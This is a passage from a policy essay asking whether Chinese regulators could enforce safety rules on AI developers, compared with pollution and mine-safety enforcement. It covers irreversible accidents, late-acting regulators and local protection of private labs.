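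Insiders would take a serious risk by speaking out. Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, said in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection, citing doctors and journalists who faced harassment and detention after raising the alarm about Covid in Wuhan. Publicity may also prevent accidents. Jia and Nie estimate that mine death rates were lower where newspapers were more common, although this result was not statistically significant when they compared different years under the same vice-governor. But newspapers could do little about secret AI training unless an insider told them about it.

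### Accidents that nobody can reverse

A plant that runs its scrubber for one month a year still spares its neighbours a month of pollution. With an irreversible accident, what matters is whether it ever happens. Suppose that an AI developer has a 1% chance of such an accident in any month without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. These figures are invented. The chance of at least one accident in a year is:

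- No safeguards: 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%
- Safeguards only during a one-month inspection: 1 − (0.99¹¹ × 0.999) ≈ 10.6%
- Safeguards all year: 1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%

With these figures, an inspection that made the developer ten times safer for a month would cut the yearly risk by less than a tenth. Going back to old practices after an inspection would therefore be a much more serious failure for an AI developer than for a power plant.

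Angela Zhang thinks the Chinese government tends to respond late. It can act forcefully in a crisis, but by then the damage may be extremely difficult or costly to reverse. Zhang's examples include Covid-19, the energy crisis of 2021 and the crackdown on property companies. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's account of a cycle in which regulators give companies room to grow, suddenly become strict and then relax again. Alibaba and Tencent, for instance, expanded freely before regulators imposed antitrust penalties in 2020.

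Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, is more favourable, praising regulators for responding quickly with targeted rules when uses of AI begin to cause tangible social concern. The two scholars broadly agree that regulators wait for a problem to appear, but disagree about whether they then act soon enough. Acting at that point may be soon enough for faked videos or addictive chatbots, which cause many small harms before they cause a large one, but it would be too late for a first accident that nobody could reverse.

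Kelley and a colleague, Bill Drexel, are more pessimistic about China in particular. In their *Foreign Affairs* article "China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe" (2023), they attribute the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to failures of simple safety measures and an authoritarian government's mishandling of the crisis. In the interview, they argue that China has a loose safety culture and suppresses the memory of its disasters, so it does not learn from them. The fall in coal-mine deaths is evidence against this general claim. However, mining regulators had thousands of deaths a year to learn from, and AI regulators may get no such warning.

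China has legal tools it could use earlier. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that the country can already hold back a dangerous model before release. (Mythos is a model that the American company Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.) But the pre-release checks do not cover training or internal use. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* looks instead to China's Emergency Response Law, which covers disaster prevention and early detection as well as response.

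### Private labs with powerful friends

Private companies make most of China's best-known models, so a large private polluter may be a better comparison than Sinopec. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined companies such as Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek and found that the state typically holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while private managers run the business. Local governments rely on financial incentives and selective oversight rather than rigid enforcement, and the companies help shape the rules.

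Local governments also compete for success in AI. Domino Theory reports that Jiangsu province is under pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang, whose capital, Hangzhou, is becoming a leader in humanoid robots. Local officials could have the same reason for protecting a successful lab that officials in Guiyang had for protecting the chilli sauce maker Laoganma. Shen and colleagues' findings on locally important firms, and Fisman and Wang's on connected ones, suggest that a company can get this kind of protection without being state-owned.

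Beijing can remove a private company's protection more easily than a state firm's. A private founder has no administrative rank. In 2020, regulators blocked the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. Angela Zhang notes that the wider crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 moved much faster than American or European regulators do. Central inspections might therefore work better on private AI developers than they have on central state firms, as long as the national leadership wanted the rules enforced.

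The table extends the comparison to other kinds of developer. Its entries are inferences from the pollution cases, not findings about AI.

| Developer | Closest polluter | Likely protector | Could a central team override the protector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab that matters to its city | Laoganma | City or provincial government | Yes |
| Lab owned by a province or city | City-owned power plant | The government that owns it | Yes, at least while the team is there |
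| Central state firm | Sinopec or Huaneng | SASAC and economic ministries | Only with firm support from the leadership |
| Secret national or military project | None | The national leadership | No |

A developer's position in this table can change even if its owner doesn't. For example, if Beijing made DeepSeek's work a national priority, the company's main protector could become the same leadership that sends the inspectors, even if its founder kept control.
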